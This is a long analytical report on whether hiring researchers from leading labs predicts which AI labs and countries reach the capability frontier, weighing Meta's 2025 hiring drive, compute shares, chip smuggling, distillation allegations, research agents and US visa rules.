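The other labs' results also depend on the date. DeepSeek's R1 was about two and a half months behind the leader when it was released in January 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 was about two weeks behind in July 2025. Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot all qualify if a lab needs only to have released one model within six months of the leader since it was founded or rebuilt. Precision is then 67%, twice the figure for the same limit on 1 September. Experienced recruits may help a lab catch up more than they help it keep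 up. Mistral, for example, had far less money than the companies it was trying to catch.

Which labs count as having reached the frontier can depend on the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its Intelligence Index, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall widened from three points to 12. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's best released model scored no higher than Kimi. If a stricter measure excluded Moonshot and DeepSeek but kept Anthropic, xAI and Meta, recall would be 100%, because every lab counted as successful would have been built by recruits.

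SSI counts as a failure only because it has released no model, product or paper, and it may have capabilities that no public index can measure. FutureSearch put the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 at 8%, down from 38% before a rumoured August launch didn't happen. FutureSearch doesn't expect SSI to have a frontier-class model until about April 2031, and thinks outsiders may learn of it only through leaks. If SSI already had such a model, precision at seven months would rise from 50% to 67%.

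### Meta's hiring drive

Meta is the most useful of the eight cases because it already had money, chips and a large research staff. It also had models on the Epoch index before and after its hiring drive, so we can compare its positions.

In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was only about a point behind the world's best model. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointing results. Critics accused Meta of manipulating benchmarks, which a company executive denied at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

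Meta's response began in June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data supplier Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as *Life After Llama* recounts. It also tried to buy SSI, according to FutureSearch. When that failed, it hired SSI's co-founder Daniel Gross. Meta also hired the three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office and Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined late in 2025. By the end of that year, Meta had reportedly taken more than 20 researchers from OpenAI alone.

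Some of the recruits soon left. According to press reports gathered by the automated research tool Keenable, Ethan Knight joined Meta from xAI and left for OpenAI, both in August 2025. According to the same reports, Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, arrived in July 2025 and moved to OpenAI in February 2026, two months before Meta released the new lab's first model. Tulloch stayed for less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he put off leaving until Meta had launched its Muse assistant and a new family of models in September 2026. A count of arrivals made in the summer of 2025 would have included people who left before the new lab released its first model.

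The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the hiring drive began. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta had by then spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the lab. The table compares each of Meta's main models with the best model available on its release date.

| Release | Model | Score | Best score at the time | Months behind |
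|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 130.0 | 2 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 144.6 | 10 |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 152.6 | 158.6 | 5 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 162.5 | 7 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 6 |

Meta halved its lag in a year, then stayed about six months behind through the summer. The improvement looked larger on the Artificial Analysis index, where Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 and Muse Spark scored 52, as The Decoder reported. Muse Wonder Full, which Meta released in October 2026, came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 on that index, according to Riley, and beat it on some long coding tasks. Two weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places on the new version of the index, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. If Artificial Analysis included Muse Wonder Full, the model scored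 at most 50, at least eight points behind the leader.

Meta's hiring drive was a broadly accurate sign, about ten months ahead, that the company would recover. Its released models gave no such sign. Around the turn of 2026, FutureSearch ranked the leading companies on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of research. Under model quality, it called Llama 4 "a bust" and noted that Meta's promised superintelligence had yet to appear. Three months later, Meta had a model within about five months of the best.

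#### Would Meta have recovered anyway?

Llama 4 was unusually weak for a company with Meta's resources, so the next model would probably have been better whoever built it. While it was hiring, Meta also bought a stake in a data supplier, reorganised its research and built new data centres. The Decoder reported that when Muse Spark came out, Wang said larger models were in development "with infrastructure scaling to match". We can't separate the effect of the hires from that of the other spending by looking at Meta alone.

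Alibaba is a rough comparison for Meta. In early April 2025, Alibaba's best model scored 133.4, almost the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Alibaba isn't known to have run a comparable hiring drive afterwards. The table shows how many points each company gained after early April.

| Points gained since early April 2025 | Meta | Alibaba | Best model from any lab |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By 8 April 2026 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
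| By 5 August 2026 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 17.9 |

After a year, Meta was 3.5 points ahead of Alibaba, or about three months of progress at the frontier. Four months later, Alibaba had made up the difference. The recruits may have sped up Meta's recovery by a few months, but Alibaba started level and got just as far with no known recruitment drive of that kind. One comparison is weak evidence, especially since each score has a margin of error of around two points and Alibaba may have had other advantages.

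Several labs also caught up at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed in July that xAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai had all come within ten points of first place since early June. Of the four, only xAI and Meta had been built by recruits from leading labs. A hiring drive at one lab can't explain why all four caught up.

### Star researchers, teams and engineers

A forecaster also needs to know whether to watch the hiring of famous researchers, groups who have already built a model together, or the engineers who keep thousands of chips working during a long training run.

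In these cases, a famous researcher's move was by itself a poor predictor of which labs would reach the frontier. SSI's founder, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and is among the best-known people in the field, yet the company has shown nothing in more than two years. SSI promised from the start to release no product before a safe superintelligence, so its silence is weak evidence that Sutskever's know-how failed to transfer, but better evidence that his move didn't help outsiders predict when SSI would reach the frontier.

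Anthropic is the strongest case for the importance of teams. Its founders had worked together at OpenAI, where Tom Brown led the engineering of GPT-3 and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish studied how performance improves as models grow. Even so, Anthropic did not top the Epoch index until February 2024, about three years after it was founded. Mistral, two of whose three founders had worked on Meta's first LLaMA model, came close to the top much sooner after its founding, when fewer companies were competing and training runs were cheaper.

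A lab can also lose the researchers it recruited. By January 2026, Thinking Machines had lost Tulloch, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and at least two others, according to Fortune (2026). The article describes a company struggling to keep researchers while it discussed raising money at a $50 billion valuation. Thinking Machines still released its first models six months later, but they were more than ten months behind the frontier. The departures may explain some of that gap, but a young lab with limited compute might have been just as far behind if everyone had stayed.

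The engineers are the hardest to assess because little is published about who they are. Meta's history suggests they are necessary but not sufficient. Its staff had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips, one of the largest runs of its day, and many were presumably still there when Llama 4 fell short. The 2025 recruits joined a company that already knew how to run a large cluster, which may be why they produced a competitive model in ten months. SSI, with 50 people and until recently much less compute, had to build that capacity first.

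At xAI, half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026, but the lab's best score still rose from 152.1 that month to 156.2 in August. By then, the company's code and other staff may have held much of what the founders knew. The lab's lag grew from three and a half months to more than five over the same period, however, so the departures may have slowed the lab.

DeepSeek and Moonshot suggest that a lab can also train its own specialists. Their engineers presumably learned by running a series of smaller models, which takes time but doesn't require anyone to move. The data cover only eight labs, and the ones with the most compute were also able to hire the most people, so the data can't separate the effects of stars, teams, engineers and compute.

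### Why press tallies are unreliable

Most of what outsiders know about these moves comes from the press. Journalists report when a company offers someone $100 million or a co-founder resigns, but rarely when an engineer who maintains a cluster changes jobs.

Tallies built from such reports vary widely, even when the same tool compiles them. In August and September 2026, Keenable answered several versions of a question about which researchers had moved between leading labs since January 2025.

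- Keenable's *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* found 57 moves between 13 labs.
- Two pages with the same title each covered seven labs over almost the same months. One version of Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* found 50 moves, and the other version of Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* found 41.
- Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* found 38.
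- A list of eight labs found only 21. To produce it, Keenable started with 55 items from press reports, then removed duplicates, contradictory reports and anyone who worked only on policy, products or infrastructure.

The choice of labs and the rules for who counts as a researcher explain some of the variation, but not why one list has four people moving from Google DeepMind to Meta, another has five and a third has ten. The lists agree better on the best-publicised route, OpenAI to Meta, which has 14 moves in two of them. But if Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, even those two lists leave out at least a third of them. The list of 21 also excludes infrastructure staff by design, so it can't help show whether those staff made the difference.

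Gaps in press coverage of hiring can make very different labs look alike. This could happen if the press reported 80% of moves by famous researchers but only 5% of moves by engineers (both numbers are invented).

| Invented example | Famous researchers hired | Engineers hired | Moves the press would report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lab A | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Lab B | 2 | 150 | 9 |

If Lab B hired five times as many people as Lab A, perhaps including all the engineers it needs for a large training run, a tally of press reports could still show no difference between them. The tally would also undercount hires at a lab that recruits quietly or works in a country with less press coverage. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have had few recruits from American frontier labs, but the absence of press reports is not good evidence of that. DeepSeek's author lists are better evidence because they also name junior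 staff.

Counting moves also gives extra weight to people who change jobs often. According to Keenable, Zoph left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026 and then joined Google DeepMind in August, which counts as two moves. Counting both may be right if he took useful knowledge to each lab. Knight's move to Meta counts as a full arrival, though he stayed only a month and can hardly have affected a model released eight months later.

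A tally is still useful as an index to the original reports. A forecaster can take names from it, check each against a company announcement or an interview, and record when the person arrived, what they had worked on and how long they stayed. Finding the engineers would also require job profiles and the contributor lists in model reports.

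## Capability that spreads without people moving

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI came close to the frontier with few recruits from leading labs, so they must have relied mainly on other routes, which migration data doesn't record. A lab can buy or rent compute, read published methods, build on open-weight models, train its models on the outputs of better ones (distillation), or discover methods itself.

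### Buying and renting compute

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries. According to Stanford HAI, the world total is equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

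A lab doesn't have to own the chips it uses or keep them in its own country. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies can generally rent them abroad legally, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

Smugglers bring in more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Grunewald thinks rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. By comparison, about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US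 government allowed their sale in December 2025.

Companies named in these reports dispute them. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, denies smuggling any. Nvidia at first failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Moonshot disputes Chinese financing documents that describe it as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China.

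Even with these chips, China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to change that. It also expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint" on Chinese AI.

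### What a compute gap is worth in months

The two countries with the most compute, the United States and China, have nearly all the frontier labs. Compute would have predicted this better than the LinkedIn migration rankings, although this rests on only two cases. It is less helpful for predicting which country will come third, because many countries share the remaining 18% of compute.

Compute can also give a rough idea of how far behind a country should be. Suppose that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Then:

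lag in months = 12 × (ln *k* + *d* ln *a*) / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

Here *k* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, *g* is the factor by which training compute grows each year, *a* is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and *d* is the number of years new methods take to reach the follower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts *g* at 4.1 for the most notable models. The table uses an assumed value of 3 for *a*. The national shares above give a *k* of 7.2. If those shares leave out all of China's rented and smuggled chips, China's true total would be roughly twice the total counted, and *k* would be 3.6.

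| Leader's compute compared with follower's | Lag if new methods arrive at once | Lag if new methods take a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7.2 times | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3.6 times | 6 months | 11 months |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This short gap suggests that new methods reach Chinese labs quickly, but it doesn't show whether they arrive through papers, open-weight models, distillation or returning researchers. It also doesn't rule out that Chinese labs discover equally good methods themselves.

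The calculation treats each country as one lab, but Epoch AI points out that the top labs don't use most of the world's AI compute. The calculation also fits individual models poorly. DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5 just over eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. At the assumed rate, better methods would have halved the compute needed in that time, so DeepSeek apparently used less than a third of what the calculation implies. DeepSeek may have had better methods of its own or learned from other models' outputs, or the compute estimates may be wrong.

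### Papers, open-weight models and independent discovery

Some published methods save a great deal of compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Its developers achieved this by removing duplicates and poor material from the training data. These results don't make OLMo a frontier model, but any lab that reads about the technique can try it.

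An open-weight model gives a new lab a bigger head start. The lab can download the model, study its design and continue training it on the lab's own data, without paying for the first stage of training, which is often the most expensive. How much this helps depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The table gives estimates of that gap from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

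| Published | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---:|
| October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber capabilities (UK institute) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI compares the average 2026 gap in general capability to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The longer lags in the lower rows come from narrower tests, so they don't show that open models are falling behind overall.

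New labs may not be able to rely on downloading recent models for long. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects Chinese developers to stop making their most powerful models freely downloadable. If American companies also keep their best models closed, a new lab will have to start from an older model.

Independent discovery is the hardest route to identify, because when two labs use the same method, one may have copied the other. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining its training in detail. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI, and published its method. DeepSeek's researchers at least knew from o1 that such a model was possible, which gave them a direction for their work.

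### Distillation and the House committees' report

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and uses them to train another model. Companies routinely distill their own models, but there is a dispute over companies that use false accounts or intermediaries to distill a competitor's model.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. The Republican chairmen conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They also say American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, and that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

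The most detailed public figures on distillation come from Anthropic and appear in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the American think tank SCSP. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP describes these as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

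The number of exchanges attributed to each company doesn't closely match the quality of its models. Moonshot had the best Chinese model in September 2026, but Anthropic attributes about four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot. DeepSeek accounts for well under 1% of the total. This doesn't show that distillation was unimportant, because a small number of well-chosen questions may be more useful than millions of ordinary ones, and a company could also have used other American models.

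The timing raises another doubt. SCSP's chart of the Epoch index shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had widened again to about nine points. The largest of the four cases, the activity that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, came later, between April and June 2026. SCSP acknowledges genuine Chinese engineering gains and warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

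DeepSeek has denied one version of the charge. When *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025, the company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model could have contained AI-written text. Alibaba denies a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

Distillation has probably helped some Chinese developers, but the public evidence doesn't establish that "much" of the country's progress depends on it. The committees received classified briefings, so they may know more than they can publish. A better test would compare the companies before and after they lost access. If Anthropic blocked the accounts on a known date, and the heaviest users' next models then fell further behind while DeepSeek's did not, the loss of distillation would be a likely reason.

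The chairmen also say it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is a model from Z.ai that an American developer found comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to a limited group five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months across a range of cyber tests. The two figures differ by only a month or two, so most of the disagreement is about whether a lag of that size is safe.

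### Talent or compute?

AI researchers used to see talent as a tighter limit than compute. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 of them for *The Main Resource Is the Human*, published in April 2023. Respondents were more likely to say they would spend extra money on hiring people than on buying compute. The survey covered AI researchers in general, most of whom never train a frontier model, and it was published less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

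Training a frontier model has since become far more expensive, and people inside the leading labs may now answer differently. OpenAI surveyed its own researchers for *Research acceleration* (November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the best coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision.

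If losing 30% of compute is as bad as losing 40% of the staff, compute matters somewhat more. Suppose a team's output is proportional to compute<sup>*α*</sup> × headcount<sup>*β*</sup>. Equal losses then mean that:

*α* / *β* = ln 0.6 / ln 0.7 ≈ 1.4

A 1% increase in compute would therefore add about 1.4 times as much output as a 1% increase in staff. This estimate is rough, because the two medians may come from different people and the question was hypothetical. Agents also do work that staff would otherwise do, so it is easier to give up staff when the agents remain. The answers describe a company that already has plenty of compute and staff, and a lab short of chips might value extra compute much more.

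Of the six labs built by recruits from leading labs, the three with the most compute were closest to the frontier, which also favours compute as the explanation. DeepSeek and Moonshot are evidence that skill can partly make up for a shortage of compute. The CSET and OpenAI surveys are easier to reconcile if talent limits most AI research while compute limits attempts to reach the frontier.

### Where a migration forecast goes wrong

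Because of these routes, a migration forecast can miss a country that acquires enough know-how without an inflow of researchers. It can also give a false alarm for a country that attracts many researchers but lacks the compute for them to train a frontier model. The United Arab Emirates and France illustrate both errors.

**The United Arab Emirates** came second in both of Stanford HAI's series for 2025, with a net gain of 4.4 to 6.5 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members, but it has no frontier lab. It is trying to fix the compute shortage. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists 5 gigawatts of announced data-centre capacity there, equal to nearly a quarter of the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. Meta's Prometheus data centre draws about 1 gigawatt.

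Announced capacity is a weak signal, however, because it can arrive late or not at all. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Foreign companies may also own or rent the chips, so a gigawatt of chips in Abu Dhabi might help an American lab more than an Emirati one. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. It links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain but Swiss territory to only one, and warns that neither kind of link establishes government control.

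France's net gain from migration in 2025 was only 0.16 per 10,000 members, yet its leading lab, Mistral, was about five months behind the frontier in July 2024. Mistral's three founders had worked in Paris for Google DeepMind and Meta, so they could start a French lab without moving countries. But Epoch AI found that by May 2025 France played only a marginal role in the world's AI computing clusters, and by September 2026 Mistral was 17 months behind. Compute would have predicted Mistral's later decline well, but not its early success.

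France is so far ahead of the Emirates in frontier AI capability, although a forecast based on LinkedIn migration data would have ranked the Emirates far higher. The Emirates could still overtake France if the planned data centres open and Emirati labs get to use them.

The other routes also affect how much an inflow of researchers should change a forecast. Let *c* be the chance that a country gets enough compute, *s* the chance that papers, open models and other routes supply the know-how it lacks, and *m* the chance that arriving researchers supply it. If the three are independent:

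chance of reaching the frontier = *c* × [1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)]

The table uses invented numbers and sets *m* at 50% for a country with a strong inflow and zero for one without.

| Invented example | *c* | *s* | Without an inflow | With an inflow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ample compute, methods mostly public | 80% | 80% | 64% | 72% |
| Ample compute, methods mostly secret | 80% | 20% | 16% | 48% |
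| Little compute, methods mostly secret | 5% | 20% | 1% | 3% |

An inflow of researchers triples the chance of success in both the second and third rows, but in the third the country still almost certainly fails. In the first row the inflow makes little difference, because the country would probably have found the know-how anyway. Migration should therefore be most informative about countries with plenty of compute when labs keep their methods secret. If Fedasiuk is right about Chinese open-weight models, migration could become a better predictor than it has been in recent years.

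### When AI systems do the research

Migration matters to forecasters because people hold the know-how, but AI systems that do research may change that. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A report OpenAI published in September found that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

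The September report also contains a more direct sign that know-how is becoming less tied to individuals. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to focus on other improvements. OpenAI links the decline to staff reports that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. British physicists got similar help by telephoning or visiting a laboratory that had a working laser. If agents can provide this help, a lab loses less irreplaceable know-how when an employee leaves and gains less new know-how when it hires someone from another lab.

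Capable AI research agents could also spread know-how to other countries. A new lab could pay for access to one, or download an open-weight equivalent some months later, and get help that once required hiring an experienced engineer. But companies may keep their newest agents for internal use, which would widen their lead before other labs benefit.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning is a minimal share of its agents' output. In the six months to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models.

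OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The evaluation organisation METR finds similar progress and uncertainty in public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

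Choosing which experiments to run is among the hardest research skills to write down, and people still do most of it. Someone who is good at it can now direct many agents and a large amount of compute, so one such person changing labs could matter more than before, even as moves by most other staff matter less. A count of all AI workers would then be an even worse predictor than it is now. OpenAI notes that compute may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, which would make a senior researcher's move to a lab without chips a weaker sign that capability will spread there.

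At OpenAI, agents seem to be taking over routine know-how faster than research judgement. Departures of senior researchers offer a way to test whether agents are taking over judgement too. If so, losing several of them should do less harm to a lab that uses agents heavily than it would have done to a similar lab a few years ago.

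## What the evidence implies for visa policy

Foreign researchers usually reach American AI companies through a doctorate at an American university. The visa rules that matter most to them are therefore those for students and new graduates, although public debate has centred on fees for workers hired from abroad.

### From a doctorate to an AI company

*Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) followed 1,757 people who finished AI-related doctorates at 20 leading American universities between 2014 and 2018. It counted people as immigrants if their first degree was from another country. Of the 522 people in the lower-income Asian group below, 96% came from China or India.

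| Country of first degree | Graduates | First job in industry | First job at a top AI employer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 839 | 51% | 26% |
| Lower-income Asian countries | 522 | 70% | 51% |
| Other countries | 396 | 58% | 38% |

Multiplying the shares by the numbers of graduates gives about 630 people who went straight to a top AI employer, two-thirds of them immigrants. But the list of top employers includes Accenture, Disney and Wells Fargo as well as Google and Nvidia, and leaves out OpenAI. The figures therefore show where large companies get their AI specialists, a much broader group than the people who train frontier models.

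The route begins when a student finds an adviser. Fry and Glennon found that immigrant students were 13 to 15 percentage points more likely than Americans to have an immigrant adviser, after controlling for university, department, earlier publications and other differences. Professors from an applicant's country can judge grades from a university that other professors may not know, and they often already know the applicant. In a survey, 60% of immigrant students said they had known their adviser before starting, compared with 45% of Americans, though only 14% of the graduates contacted replied.

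Students from the lower-income Asian group were about 22 percentage points more likely than Americans to do an industry internship. Of those surveyed in this group, 27% said their adviser had helped arrange it, compared with 5% of Americans. An internship lets a company judge someone whose earlier record is hard for it to evaluate. Among graduates who went to top AI employers, those from this group were the most likely to have joined through an internship.

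This evidence doesn't prove that advisers or internships caused the hiring. These students were already more interested in industry when they arrived, and may have chosen their advisers for that reason. The sequence from adviser to internship to job is still useful for visa policy because a different rule governs each step.

| Step | Main American rule |
|---|---|
| Starting a doctorate | F-1 student visa, with no annual limit |
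| Internship | Training permission attached to the student visa |
| First job | Optional Practical Training (OPT), for 12 months, or up to 36 in science and engineering |
| Staying longer | Usually an H-1B work visa, which an employer must request |

A 2020 proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to Chinese institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. It does not cover undergraduates. President Trump set no end date, and President Biden kept it in force.

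OPT has no employer lottery or annual limit. Fry and Glennon give its length as 36 months in the March 2026 revision of their paper. That length also affects the kind of job people take. One student told them "it's much riskier to go the postdoc route", because a temporary university post could use up the OPT period.

### The H-1B lottery and its fees

The United States offers 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, 20,000 of them for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from this cap. When companies ask for more visas than there are, the government holds a lottery.

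Since February 2026, the H-1B lottery has favoured higher-paid workers under a Department of Homeland Security rule (2025). The rule uses four wage levels, the lowest starting at about the 17th percentile of local pay for an occupation and the highest at about the 67th, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments*. Workers get one to four entries depending on their level, according to Particle's *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027*.

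The odds interact with OPT. Someone with 12 months of work permission can normally enter one lottery, while someone with 36 months can enter three. If the chance of selection in each lottery is *p*, then:

chance of selection in *n* lotteries = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table holds the odds constant from year to year. The figure for the lowest level is a quarter of that for the highest, in line with the number of entries.

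| Wage level | One lottery | Three lotteries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest | 61% | 94% |
| Third | 46% | 84% |
| Second | 31% | 67% |
| Lowest | 15% | 39% |

A junior research scientist earning about $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic would very probably be at the highest H-1B wage level. Cutting OPT from three years to one would raise that person's chance of never being selected in the H-1B lottery from 6% to 39%. Start-ups that pay partly in shares may offer lower salaries, which would give their hires worse odds. The most accomplished researchers can also apply for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual cap.

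In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The fee does not apply to people who switch from a student visa without leaving the United States (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). It would therefore not apply to most AI doctoral graduates hired in the United States, though it would apply to a graduate who had already gone home to Beijing.

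Courts have disagreed about whether the H-1B fee is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, and another in Massachusetts struck it down on 8 June 2026 as a tax that Congress had not authorised, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In July an appeals court refused to suspend the Massachusetts ruling. The law firm Fredrikson does not expect that court's final decision until 2027. But in September Trump extended the fee to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The fee was still blocked in mid-October, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), which summarises a Congressional Research Service report.

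A separate proposal would affect AI graduates much more. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap, including those for people with advanced American degrees. The department published it in August and took comments until 24 September. Spread over a three-year visa, the fee would be about $34,000 a year, which is 10% of a $350,000 salary or 29% of a $120,000 salary at a start-up. A frontier lab could easily afford the fee, but some start-ups could not. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes a prediction by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the fee could leave some of the 85,000 visas unused.

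The Department of Labor also wants to raise the minimum pay for foreign workers. Its March proposal would lift the entry level from about the 17th percentile of local pay to the 34th. By November the rule had reached final review at the White House budget office, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026). The increase would probably make little difference to frontier labs, which already pay far more.

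The changes may affect universities first. They are exempt from the H-1B cap, but the $100,000 fee applied to them when they recruited from overseas. IANS reports that new petitions by cap-exempt employers for overseas recruits fell by 91% during the fee's first eight months. Hiring may have fallen less, because some employers may have been waiting for the courts or using other visas. In January 2026 the governor of Texas also told public universities to stop sponsoring H-1B workers without written permission from a state agency.

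If these limits reduce the number of foreign professors, they could weaken the first step in the route that Fry and Glennon describe. The effect on AI companies would take years to appear, because the students those professors would have recruited would need five or six years to finish their doctorates. H-1B approvals at OpenAI would look normal in the meantime.

### China's K visa and Britain's Global Talent visa

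China opened its K visa in October 2025 to young science and technology graduates, who can move there without a job offer or an employer's sponsorship. China has also offered foreign researchers lucrative grants over the past two years, according to The Straits Times.

Britain's Global Talent visa, which opened in 2020, also requires no job offer. Britain assesses the researcher, who normally needs a major prize or an endorsement from an approved body such as the Royal Society. Visa holders can stay for up to five years at a time, and they can change employers freely or start a company. The American H-1B is tied to a particular job, so a worker who wants to change jobs needs the new employer to file another petition.

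Neither visa has a clear record in frontier AI. Carnegie's 2025 sample included only about 100 people with foreign first degrees working in China, but the conference took place two months after the K visa opened, so the low number reflects how little China drew on foreigners before the visa could have had much effect. Britain's visa is older, but Google DeepMind was already in London in 2020, so the visa can't explain why Britain has a frontier lab.

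A better test would be to count the people who arrived on each visa with experience training frontier models, then check how many were still in the country after three years. Total approvals would mostly measure how many scientists in all fields had applied.

Researchers who move to a country with little compute may work remotely for a foreign lab or leave again. China's K visa has an advantage here because Chinese labs near the frontier can offer foreign researchers work on large models.

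### Do American limits keep researchers in China?

Visa restrictions could spread frontier capability if people the United States turns away join labs in rival countries. Carnegie attributes the rise in China's retention of researchers to both tighter American visa rules and jobs in China's AI industry, but does not separate their effects.

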